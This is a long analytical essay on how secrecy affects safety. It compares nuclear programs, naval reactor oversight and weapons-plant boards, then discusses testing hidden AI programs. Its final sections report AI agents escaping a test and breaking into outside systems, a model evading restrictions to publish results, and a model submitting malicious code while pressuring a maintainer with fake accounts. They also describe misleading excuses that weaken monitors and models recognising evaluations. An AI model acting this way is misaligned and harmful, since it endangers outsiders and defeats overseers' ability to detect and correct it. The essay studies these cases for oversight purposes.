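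There is much less evidence that losing the regulator caused the accident. The Kalpakkam plant was five years old in 2003, so it had spent roughly its first two years under the board, and it apparently lacked the monitors then too. BARC had also been careless before 2000. Ramana and Kumar quote a newspaper report that in December 1991 its managers had six contract labourers spend almost eight hours digging down to a burst radioactive pipe, with no protective gear or radiation badges. Outlook's *Reprocessing* notes that reprocessing plants have had numerous accidents around the world, so comparing Kalpakkam with a power station partly compares two technologies.

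The power stations overseen by the board also had bad accidents. In 1993 a turbine fire at Narora blacked out the plant and drove the operators from the control room. In 1994 about 130 tonnes of concrete fell from the dome of an unfinished reactor at Kaiga. The board's former chairman said the board had not checked the design because it had almost no civil engineers. Businessworld's *4 contract workers exposed to radiation at n plant* reports doses of up to 91 millisieverts at Kakrapar, three times the annual limit.

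The doses at Kalpakkam were several times higher than that, but too few incidents are known to establish a rate for either half of the industry. Outsiders cannot see the workers' health records, and even the published counts conflict. After workers at Kaiga took in radioactive water in 2009, Frontline's *Misplaced trust* (2010) reported that 65 of them had exceeded the dose limit, while the board counted two.

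The board helped establish what had gone wrong at Kaiga in 1994. According to the former chairman, the power company wrote a report that tried to cover up its engineers' negligence, but members of the Atomic Energy Commission from outside the department rejected it, and the commission accepted the board's report, which gave the real reasons. He had an interest in defending the board, though he also admitted that it had missed the design errors beforehand.

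### What the staff at Oak Ridge were told

During the Second World War, the American bomb project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Army restricted what the two sites could share with each other. In *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2006), Wilcox, a chemist who arrived at Oak Ridge in 1943, recalls that the staff could refer to uranium only by a codename, under threat of imprisonment.

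They had not heard about the danger of a criticality accident. If enough uranium-235 or plutonium collects in one place, it starts a chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby. The amount needed depends on the container's shape and what the material is mixed with. Water slows neutrons, as the graphite did at Chernobyl, so a solution can become dangerous with far less uranium than a lump of metal.

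Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how Los Alamos found out that the Oak Ridge staff did not know the danger of handling enriched uranium in solution. The staff kept mismeasuring uranium-235, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting them, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material in the same way, and they said they would. The Army had known roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much at once, but not that in water a hundredth of that amount might be enough to start a dangerous chain reaction.

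Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to inspect the entire plant. Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's did the same for boxes of dry powder. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman went to Oak Ridge with both sets of figures. He found that Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. The simple remedies were to space the boxes out and add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons.

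The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the rules without the physics. Feynman answered that people could not obey the rules unless they understood how things worked. He added, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

Feynman was a famous storyteller and told this story some thirty years later. Official records support the outline. He did lead a Los Alamos group that worked on how neutrons spread through uranium, and Christy did most of the calculations for a small reactor that ran on uranium solution. But the records show that Oak Ridge knew more than Feynman claimed. The designers of K-25, one of its uranium plants, had received safe limits from Edward Teller and his colleagues at Los Alamos and had planned the equipment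 around them. Feynman also exaggerated when he said that the plant would have blown up. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 22 such accidents in processing plants, which killed nine people but damaged no equipment.

If both Feynman and the records are right, some designers knew the limits, but the people moving the containers did not know there were any. K-25's managers later taught supervisors about the hazard, including those without technical training, because they needed the information to work safely.

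Oak Ridge is the clearest comparison available, because the plant, the staff, the Army and the wartime deadlines stayed the same and only what the staff knew changed. However, nobody can know whether an accident would have happened without Segrè's visit, and most of the details come from one man's memory. The danger came from compartmentalisation rather than from hiding the plant from the public, so the Army could remove the danger without telling outsiders anything.

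### Criticality accidents in the Soviet Union and the United States

McLaughlin and his American and Russian co-authors provide something rare, a count of the same kind of accident in a secretive country and a more open one. Their 22 accidents all happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, where nobody intended a chain reaction. (Another 38 involved experiments and research reactors.)

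| Country | Up to 1964 | 1965 to 1999 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| United States | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the 13 were at Mayak, including the earliest, on 15 March 1953. Two operators there transferred plutonium solution into a vessel that the log listed as empty. It already held some, and the combined 842 grams exceeded the 500-gram limit. One operator saw the solution foam and felt that the vessel was hot. The building had no criticality alarm, and nobody had trained the operators about this hazard.

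The Soviet Union, the more secretive country, had 13 of the 20 accidents and the United States had 7, but this difference could be chance. If each accident had been equally likely to happen in either country, a split at least this uneven would still come up about one time in four. Production could also explain the difference. The accidents became frequent in both countries when output rose steeply in the late 1950s, and if Soviet plants handled 1.9 times as much material as American ones, the two countries had the same accident rate per unit of material.

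Six of the seven American accidents happened at government nuclear sites, where much of the work was also classified. But staff at Los Alamos circulated accounts of the accidents so that others would not repeat the mistakes, and in 1967 William Stratton, who later doubted the reports of an explosion at Mayak, published the first edition of the review.

The second edition, in 1989, described eight accidents in processing plants, seven American and one British. It included none of the 12 that the Soviet Union had had by then. Anyone who used it to compare Soviet and American plants would have concluded that the Soviet plants had had no accidents. Secrecy can therefore make a program look safer than an open one, and the 13 Russian accidents now listed may not be all of them. Their descriptions rest on old notes and the memories of people who knew about them. According to *Systematics of Reconstructed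 Process Facility Criticality Accidents*, even the accidents on the list are not described well enough to justify detailed modelling.

Soviet engineers did learn from their own accidents. Before 1953 nearly all their vessels had shapes that suited production but made a chain reaction easier, and by 1968 they had replaced more than 95 per cent of them. In both countries, accidents fell from about one a year around 1960 to about one every ten years. The Americans may have improved sooner, since six of their seven accidents came before 1965, but again the numbers are too small to be sure. The Americans had also published their mistakes, so only Soviet engineers could have learned from the other country's accidents.

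The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) credits shared lessons, better oversight, new standards and sturdier designs for the fall in accidents. Stiffer penalties probably had little to do with it. Since the mid-1970s, the society says, an accident has tended to close a plant for a very long time, but most of the fall came about ten years earlier. Fear of blame did harm too. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one death to a supervisor who improvised to get a process back within its limits before his managers found out.

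The private uranium recovery plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, was licensed but still had a fatal accident in July 1964. An operator mistook a correctly labelled bottle of concentrated uranium solution for a weak one and poured it into a tank. He died 49 hours later. The plant had been using the tank for a process that its licence did not cover, and no regulator had visited in the 131 days since the plant opened.

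### Accidents in open programs

Some of the best-known accidents of the past fifty years happened at places that nobody was hiding.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same thing had happened 18 months earlier at an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, without serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

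In the spring of 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, an often severe lung disease, in the laboratory. The infection spread to seven other people, and the mother of one of the researchers died. In the previous eight months, one researcher in Singapore and another in Taiwan had also caught SARS in laboratories, and both cases were public.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that waves of more than 15 metres could reach the site. But it put off building defences and gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

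None of the programs was hidden, but all three accidents followed a precursor or a clear warning that someone had failed to act on, as did the accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya power station.

Openness made much more difference to what people learned afterwards. A presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island within seven months, and American power companies set up an institute that year to share reports of operating problems. The Japanese commission on Fukushima took about 16 months. After accidents in the Soviet Union, the delays were too long for haste or scarcity to explain. The Soviet authorities took about five years to admit in full what the control rods had done at Chernobyl. An admission about Sverdlovsk took 13 years, and one about Mayak took 32.

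One-party rule might explain the accidents, but China's experience with SARS suggests that it is not the whole explanation. After the disease appeared there in late 2002, officials concealed the size of the outbreak for months, and more than 5,000 people in mainland China eventually caught it. In 2004, under the same party, the authorities announced a laboratory outbreak of SARS within days of identifying the cases and isolated hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak stopped at nine cases. Doctors were also much better prepared in 2004 because they knew the virus and could test for it. The comparison therefore supports early disclosure but does not show how many infections it prevented.

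Publishing the lessons of an accident does not guarantee that anyone will use them. The Japanese company had more than thirty years of public reports on Three Mile Island, and it still put off dealing with a known hazard.

### Which routes the comparisons support

Of the five routes from secrecy to accidents, the comparisons best support the one in which workers do not understand the hazard. Oak Ridge comes closest to a case where only secrecy changed, and the Mayak operators of 1953 lacked the same knowledge, with worse results. There is also fairly good evidence that secrecy makes an accident worse once it has begun. Most of that evidence comes from Sverdlovsk and the other Soviet cases, but it is less confounded than the rest, because a deadline gives nobody a reason to keep doctors from learning what their patients have.

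The evidence that secrecy causes programs to miss precursors is mixed. Open programs also miss them, but after an accident they inform other operators years or decades sooner than secret programs do. The claim that secrecy causes accidents by letting those in charge escape penalties has the weakest support. At Kalpakkam, the people who suffered for the accident, apart from the injured, were the union's organisers, but those in charge can also escape punishment in open programs. Japanese courts, for example, acquitted the former executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company of criminal negligence.

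The effect of independent review is harder to judge, because the reviewers in these comparisons were weak. The Indian board had almost no civil engineers, and the American regulators had not visited Wood River Junction. Even so, the board closed Kakrapar much faster than anyone closed Kalpakkam. A fairer test would be a secret program whose reviewers had expertise and the power to stop work, such as the US Navy's reactor program.

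## Secret programs that kept independent safety review

The US Navy has run reactors of classified design since the 1950s and says that none has ever had an accident. The Soviet Navy's reactors were also secret, but *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) counts six accidents in which Soviet ship reactors lost their cooling and five in which a chain reaction started by mistake. Both programs were classified rather than hidden, since everyone knew that the submarines existed.

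### How the US Navy checks its reactors

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded the American program in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. Its headquarters, Naval Reactors, is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Its director now serves for eight years by law, the longest fixed term in the American military. A director who cuts corners will therefore probably still be in charge when the consequences appear.

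NASA, the US space agency, was studying the Naval Reactors office for ideas when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. In findings published that July, NASA (2003) reported that the office controls everything to do with the reactors but does not command the ships. The admirals who need a submarine at sea therefore do not set the rules for its reactor. The main contractors get a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early.

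An engineer who wants to change something must get written agreement from every specialist the change affects. The director receives a copy of each proposal and personally settles any objection the engineers cannot resolve. The section responsible for reactor safety has an equal voice in these decisions but no veto.

Naval Reactors also keeps its own inspectors at the shipyards. They arrive unannounced on any shift and can stop unsafe work immediately. A separate board examines each ship's crew every year.

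Crews and training sites must report even trivial faults, and headquarters shares the reports with other units, so the program can learn from precursors without publishing anything. By 1991, the program's nine land-based prototype reactors had produced 12,000 reports. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, read more than 1,700 and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes in training. After each event, the people involved meet quickly to establish the facts without assigning blame.

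Its staff also study other organizations' accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. By May 2003, one of its laboratories had held 143 sessions of a seminar on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The Navy keeps its reactor designs secret from outsiders but teaches its operators how the reactors work. Rickover insisted that operators understand why they were doing something as well as what to do, a principle the Army colonel at Oak Ridge had to be persuaded to accept. Recruits spend 24 weeks in the classroom on reactor theory and another 24 learning to run a working reactor, and they must qualify again on their own ship.

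Some of the naval reactor program's reviewers come from outside it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power stations, not naval reactors, but it and its reactor safety advisory committee review the classified safety analyses for each new naval design. In the early 1990s the GAO spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and prototype sites, with unrestricted access to staff and records. It told Congress it had found "no significant deficiencies".

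Naval Reactors is still far from the independent regulator that INSAG thought Chernobyl had needed. It oversees the design of the reactors, manages the work and enforces the rules, much as the Soviet weapons ministry did. The outsiders seem to have found very little. They may have helped mainly by making the staff expect an inspection, or the program may have been good enough to pass one. NASA's description needs some caution because the head of reactor safety at Naval Reactors helped to write and check it. The GAO's verdict is more independent, but it did not cover ships at sea.

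### How good the American record is

The claim of a perfect record comes from the program itself. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment, in more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and 177 million miles at sea.

Outsiders can check parts of this. The program has published environmental reports every year since the 1960s, and the Environmental Protection Agency and state governments do their own surveys. It also publishes its workers' radiation doses, most recently in Mueller, Caskey and Tyson's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (2026). Johns Hopkins University studied more than 370,000 shipyard workers. According to the program, neither that study nor three earlier university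 studies linked any cancer risk to radiation exposure.

Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, knew of no Western naval reactor that had lost its cooling or started a chain reaction by mistake. He used both official and activist sources but trusted neither fully, since navies have reason to play accidents down and their opponents to exaggerate them. Two American nuclear submarines sank, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, killing 228 people. Ølgaard did not blame the reactor for either loss, though by the Navy's account the Thresher's reactor shut down when the crew needed its power to reach the surface.

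The Navy's clean record over 7,600 reactor-years is not good evidence that its reactors are safer than civilian ones. Civilian power stations have had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected about one accident and would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

The US Navy's record of no reactor accidents is much better evidence that its reactors are safer than Soviet naval reactors. Ølgaard estimated about one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, using a list on which 35 of the 41 credible events were Soviet or Russian. At that rate, the US Navy would have had seven or eight accidents by now, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand.

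### What went wrong on Soviet submarines

In July 1961, while the submarine K-19 was at sea, a pipe in its reactor's cooling system began to leak. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat, and the submarine had no working emergency cooling. As the fuel reached about 800 °C, crew members went into the reactor compartment for five to ten minutes at a time to build a makeshift cooling system. Eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks.

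Reistad and Ølgaard think testers probably weakened the pipe before the submarine entered service, when they mistakenly put the system under twice its working pressure. Robertson, in *Beyond Chernobyl*, blames welders who damaged the pipe during construction, and says the builders never fitted a backup cooling system. On either account, the fault dated from the shipyard. An inspector with the power to reject the ship would almost certainly have noticed that it had no backup, even if he had missed the damaged pipe.

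The worst accident happened on 10 August 1985 at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok. Workers had just refueled a submarine's reactor and found that the lid was not sitting properly. They lifted the lid again with the control rods still attached. A beam above the lid was supposed to stop it from rising too far, but they had placed it wrongly. The rods came out with the lid and the reactor exploded, killing ten people and throwing some of the fuel out of the submarine.

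A nearly identical accident had happened on another submarine in February 1965. There too, workers had to lift a badly seated lid after refuelling and had set the beam too high. According to one source, nobody understood what had happened, so they tried again a few days later and set off a second chain reaction. It is unclear whether anyone had told the workers at Chazhma Bay about this, but even if they knew, they had no procedure that prevented the same mistake.

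The crew of K-27, by contrast, saw the danger. The submarine's reactors used a liquid metal coolant that needed regular cleaning to remove particles of oxide. In May 1968 the cleaning was due, but the navy overruled the crew's protests and ordered the submarine to take part in an exercise. The particles blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. On an American submarine, Naval Reactors would have decided whether the reactor was fit to run, and it was not responsible for carrying out exercises.

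The secrecy continued long after the accidents. Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer, compiled a report on the fleet's nuclear hazards for Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. He spent 11 months in custody, and Russia's Supreme Court acquitted him in 2000. The case established that all his information came from open sources. When Bellona (2003) asked the defence ministry to declassify information about the submarine accidents, the navy's commander replied that he knew of no open sources about them.

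But the two navies differed in more than how they reviewed safety. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up, and its first generation of nuclear submarines had far more accidents than later ones, so better engineering explains part of the improvement. The Americans also hurried, getting their first nuclear submarine to sea less than seven years after Rickover's office opened, but they had more money and soon settled on one basic type of reactor. The comparison shows that a secret reactor program is not bound to have accidents, but it doesn't show how much of the American success came from inspection and how much from good design, though K-27 is a fairly direct example of harm that an independent technical authority could have prevented.

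### A safety board for the weapons plants

American nuclear weapons plants had a much worse record than the Navy. According to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, secret sites from Washington state to South Carolina contaminated air, soil and water for some forty years with little outside oversight. By the 1980s the press was reporting on the damage, and Congress investigated.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the board's legal mission, which is to advise the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the plants. This dual role was the weakness the board had to correct. Congress left Naval Reactors outside the board's jurisdiction.

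The board is supposed to have five members, all civilians and recognised experts in nuclear safety. According to DNFSB, the president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress funds the board separately from the Energy Department. Its staff have security clearances, and some work permanently at the major sites. The board can hold hearings and summon witnesses, and it publishes its letters and inspectors' reports, leaving out anything classified.

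The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can make formal recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot order a plant to close. The public response gives Congress and the press something to ask about, but a secretary who does not mind the questions can carry on as before.

The department has also resisted the board's scrutiny. In 2018 it issued an order narrowing the board's access to sites and information. Congress responded in its defence act for 2020 by giving the board a right to prompt and unrestricted access. But the same act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

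The board then fell to two members in January 2025 and to one that October, Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. It needs three for a quorum, and after a year without a quorum it could give only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. Before leaving, the acting chairman delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department, according to the Exchange Monitor. The technical staff have continued their inspections.

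The activist site nuclear-news wrote in *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (August 2026) that the board still had only one member, and blamed administrations of both parties for failing to fill the seats. It also accused the Department of Energy of restricting inspectors' access at Los Alamos as the laboratory increased production of plutonium cores for warheads. The site is hostile to the industry, but the board itself has complained. Its chair told Congress over the summer that the board could not get unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

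Internal oversight has shrunk at the same time. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports that the GAO found staff cuts had led the agency in charge of the weapons plants to reduce its oversight of how they secure nuclear material. A government can thus weaken its secret reviewers without abolishing them, by leaving posts empty and withholding documents. In this case, at least, the reviewers could tell Congress, and the public found out.

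### What secret review needs, and which AI programs could have it

The American cases suggest three conditions for independent safety review of a secret program. The government or company has to acknowledge that the program exists. The reviewer needs its own authority and budget, so that the people under review cannot overrule it or cut its funding. And someone outside the program must be able to act on what the reviewer finds.

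Publicly acknowledging a program did little on its own to make it safer. The American weapons plants polluted their surroundings for decades even though people knew about them. Acknowledgement helped the Navy more, perhaps because the Navy had more to lose. Its nuclear ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and a serious accident could close many of those ports.

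The Navy's inspectors can stop a job, while the safety board can only recommend, and this difference shows most clearly why reviewers need authority. They also need someone outside who can act. Congress restored the board's legal right of access after the department narrowed it, but Congress has not made the department honour that right in full, and the president has not filled the board's seats.

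A classified state AI project could meet all three conditions if the government acknowledged the project, cleared a small body of specialists to inspect it, and had them report to a legislative committee that controls its funding. The first inspectors might come from the government institutes that already test AI models. The safety board's empty seats show that this kind of review works only while the government wants it to, and a government that believes it is in a race may not. The reviewers would also have a harder job than the Navy's, because AI developers replace their models within months. By 2003 Naval Reactors had developed 27 reactor designs in 55 years, and it avoided changes without a clear benefit.

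A company that uses an unreleased model for its own work could meet the first condition by telling a reviewer about the model. But a reviewer who depends on the company for fees and access has no authority or budget of their own. Only a law could reliably provide these, along with a regulator able to order the company to stop.

The leaders of a project that breaches an international agreement cannot acknowledge that it exists, so they cannot follow the Navy's example in full. They could still copy the Navy by appointing inspectors who do not answer to the project's managers and who can halt work. The head of government could act on the inspectors' findings. Few more people would need to know the secret, since ten inspectors would add only 2 per cent to a staff of 500.

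But those ten would be unusually dangerous to the project. Compartmentalisation can keep most of the 500 from realising that they are breaking an agreement, but inspectors have to see how the parts fit together. The leaders would have to trust every inspector with the whole secret, and would be tempted to choose inspectors for loyalty rather than willingness to object.

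## Safety testing inside a hidden AI program

Instruments in Sweden detected Soviet fallout, and anthrax from Sverdlovsk infected livestock downwind. A flawed AI model releases nothing that an instrument could detect, so it can make some bad or dishonest decisions in a computing centre for months without leaving any sign outside.

If a hidden program's model can reach the internet, outsiders may see signs of an accident. In July 2026, agents (AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The victim of a break-in may notice it but may not be able to tell whose model was responsible. Keeping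 a hidden program's models offline would protect outsiders from such break-ins, but it would also remove the one trace of an accident that they might find.

In some ways an AI model is easier to test than a reactor. Engineers could not have repeatedly shut down an RBMK from a dangerous state to measure how often it exploded. Even in secret, developers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, in a simulated network where nothing real can break. But engineers with good enough computers can calculate what a reactor will do, and nobody can yet do that for a large AI model. A reactor also runs the same way during an inspection as at any other time, whereas some AI models now recognise when someone is testing them.

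### Why a hidden program would test its models

A plant that sometimes leaked could still supply the Soviet army with all the anthrax it wanted. But an AI model that ignores instructions or cuts corners is not much use to its owner, so even a government that cared nothing for the public would want to know whether its model followed instructions.

A hidden program also has an unusually strong reason to contain its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was told to share its results only inside the company. The model got around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but outsiders had already seen the method and begun to use it. If a government were secretly breaking an agreement, one such post might expose its whole program.

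But these reasons apply only to failures that hurt the owner. Mayak could make the usable plutonium it needed while poisoning the Techa. OpenAI points out that the persistence that makes its long-running models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A manager with a deadline may not mind if a model breaks someone else's rule to finish a task. A hidden program would therefore probably test thoroughly for obedience and containment, but much less for harm to outsiders.

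### Who runs evaluations, and what they cost

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The results can determine which safeguards a developer uses. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework, which OpenAI has been rewriting since August, requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if nobody intends to release it.

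Alignment evaluations test whether a model does what its developers intend and respects the limits they set. Some check for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay real work by the company's staff to see how the model would have handled it. Developers also measure how easily a monitor can catch misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They attack their own containment, sometimes with their strongest models, to find weaknesses before they are exploited.

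A hidden program could still run all of these tests using its own staff, who already know some or all of the secret. The main burden would be computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring during development requires 20 per cent more computing. A program with a fixed number of chips would then have about 83 per cent of them left for everything else. If it bought more chips instead, it would have a larger computing centre to hide, which matters most to a program that is breaking limits on computing. Its testers would also need to know what the model can do and what it is for, and compartmentalisation is meant to restrict that knowledge.

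Developers also bring in outside evaluators under contract. In November 2026 OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four research groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company's chief executive had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the arrangement falls far short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

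Contracted evaluators would add few people and little computing to a hidden program, but they would make it much easier to discover. They make their living by publishing and by working for several developers, so they have colleagues, clients and readers who would notice if they disappeared into a secret project. Medvedev noticed the same thing about Soviet radiation biologists. A state could give some evaluators security clearances, but a program in breach of an agreement could hardly approach them, because anyone who turned down the job would already know enough to expose it.

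The remaining group of testers is government institutes. The best known, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests models from foreign companies. For a classified state project, a government institute may be the easiest outside tester to admit, since its staff already work for the state. A government that was breaking an agreement would be more nervous about admitting the institute's specialists, because they deal with foreign companies and researchers all the time and would be among the first people foreign inspectors wanted to question.

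### What British testers found in Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 illustrates what outside testers can add. In July 2026 the institute set several models a cybersecurity challenge, with live internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm.

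Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. The institute wanted to know whether this mistake explained the attack. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described a simulated replay of the incident. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or stopped it and asked it about the situation.

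With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 facts, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An ordinary safety interview would have missed this, because the model answered the questions correctly and then attacked when it went back to work.

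The model often excused its attacks with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was also an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Such excuses make a developer's own monitoring less reliable. Anthropic had already concluded from an earlier incident that its monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

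Because the institute had models from two companies, it could also find out how common the problem was. Of seven models in the replay, six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between words and actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A hidden program could try similar experiments on rivals' released models, but it would lack the institute's access to their full reasoning and could not switch off their filters.

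However, the institute found the original problem partly through its own mistake. It had left real people within reach of the agents, and UK AISI's security team, rather than the people running the test, noticed odd data transfers. Anthropic then analyzed the same events itself, which a capable team in a hidden program could also do. But that team could not easily reproduce a second group of testers who had set the model a task its developer had not thought of. As in the earlier illustration of successive checks, outsiders add most when they look for different faults than the developer does.

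Outsiders can also help just by asking for records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins by its models. The company found a fourth only after it began assembling files to share with METR.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, out of the replay because it showed too much awareness that its surroundings were simulated for them to trust the results. Forkast reports that when Astra reasoned at length, Apollo Research saw signs in 41.1 per cent of samples that the model was aware it was being evaluated. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that OpenAI published with that newer model in November, describes more signs of this awareness.

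Good test results have become harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model in the replay, never attacked, but the researchers think part of this improvement may come from the model suspecting an alignment test more often than earlier models did, rather than from better behaviour.

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once need enough runs to bring that figure down to 0.05. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does at random in 41.1 per cent of runs.

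| How often the model misbehaves in real use | Runs needed if it never recognises a test | Runs needed if it recognises 41.1% of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 508 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,085 |

The institute's 122 runs would have had only an 11 per cent chance of revealing something that happens once in a thousand. A program of any size could afford a few thousand more runs, so the right-hand column looks like a nuisance rather than a disaster. But recognition is unlikely to be random. If a model recognises every test of a particular kind and behaves well in all of them, no number of runs will reveal the fault. (It is also possible for a model to recognise a test and misbehave anyway, in which case the left-hand column applies.)

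Tests that resemble real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests, and the easiest way to build them is from records of real work. OpenAI did this after limited use by its own staff revealed failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. A hidden program could do the same in secret. But it would have fewer kinds of work to draw on than a company with millions of customers, and it would learn of each failure only after the model had access to real systems.

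If a model notes in its reasoning that a situation is simulated and then does something terrible, managers with a schedule to keep also have an excuse to dismiss the result. They can argue that the model would never have done it in a real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway, partly because some models also describe real situations as simulations. Mythos 5 did this during the original attack. Outside testers are more likely to follow the advice because they have no schedule to protect.

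### Models that the public never sees

A company's unreleased models are the nearest thing to a hidden AI program that outsiders know about. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them. They found almost no governance of this stage. The Hugging Face break-in seemed to support their concern, because a rule that applied only on release would not have covered the main model involved. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

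OpenAI has since set out how it tests such models in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A model passes through three stages, with a safety review between them. During research it stays in a closed environment with no internet access, because the company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Next, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the staff's messages and the company's source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk, and the model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can catch misconduct. The last stage is public release. The scheme provides for outside testing only at this stage, and only for the most capable models.

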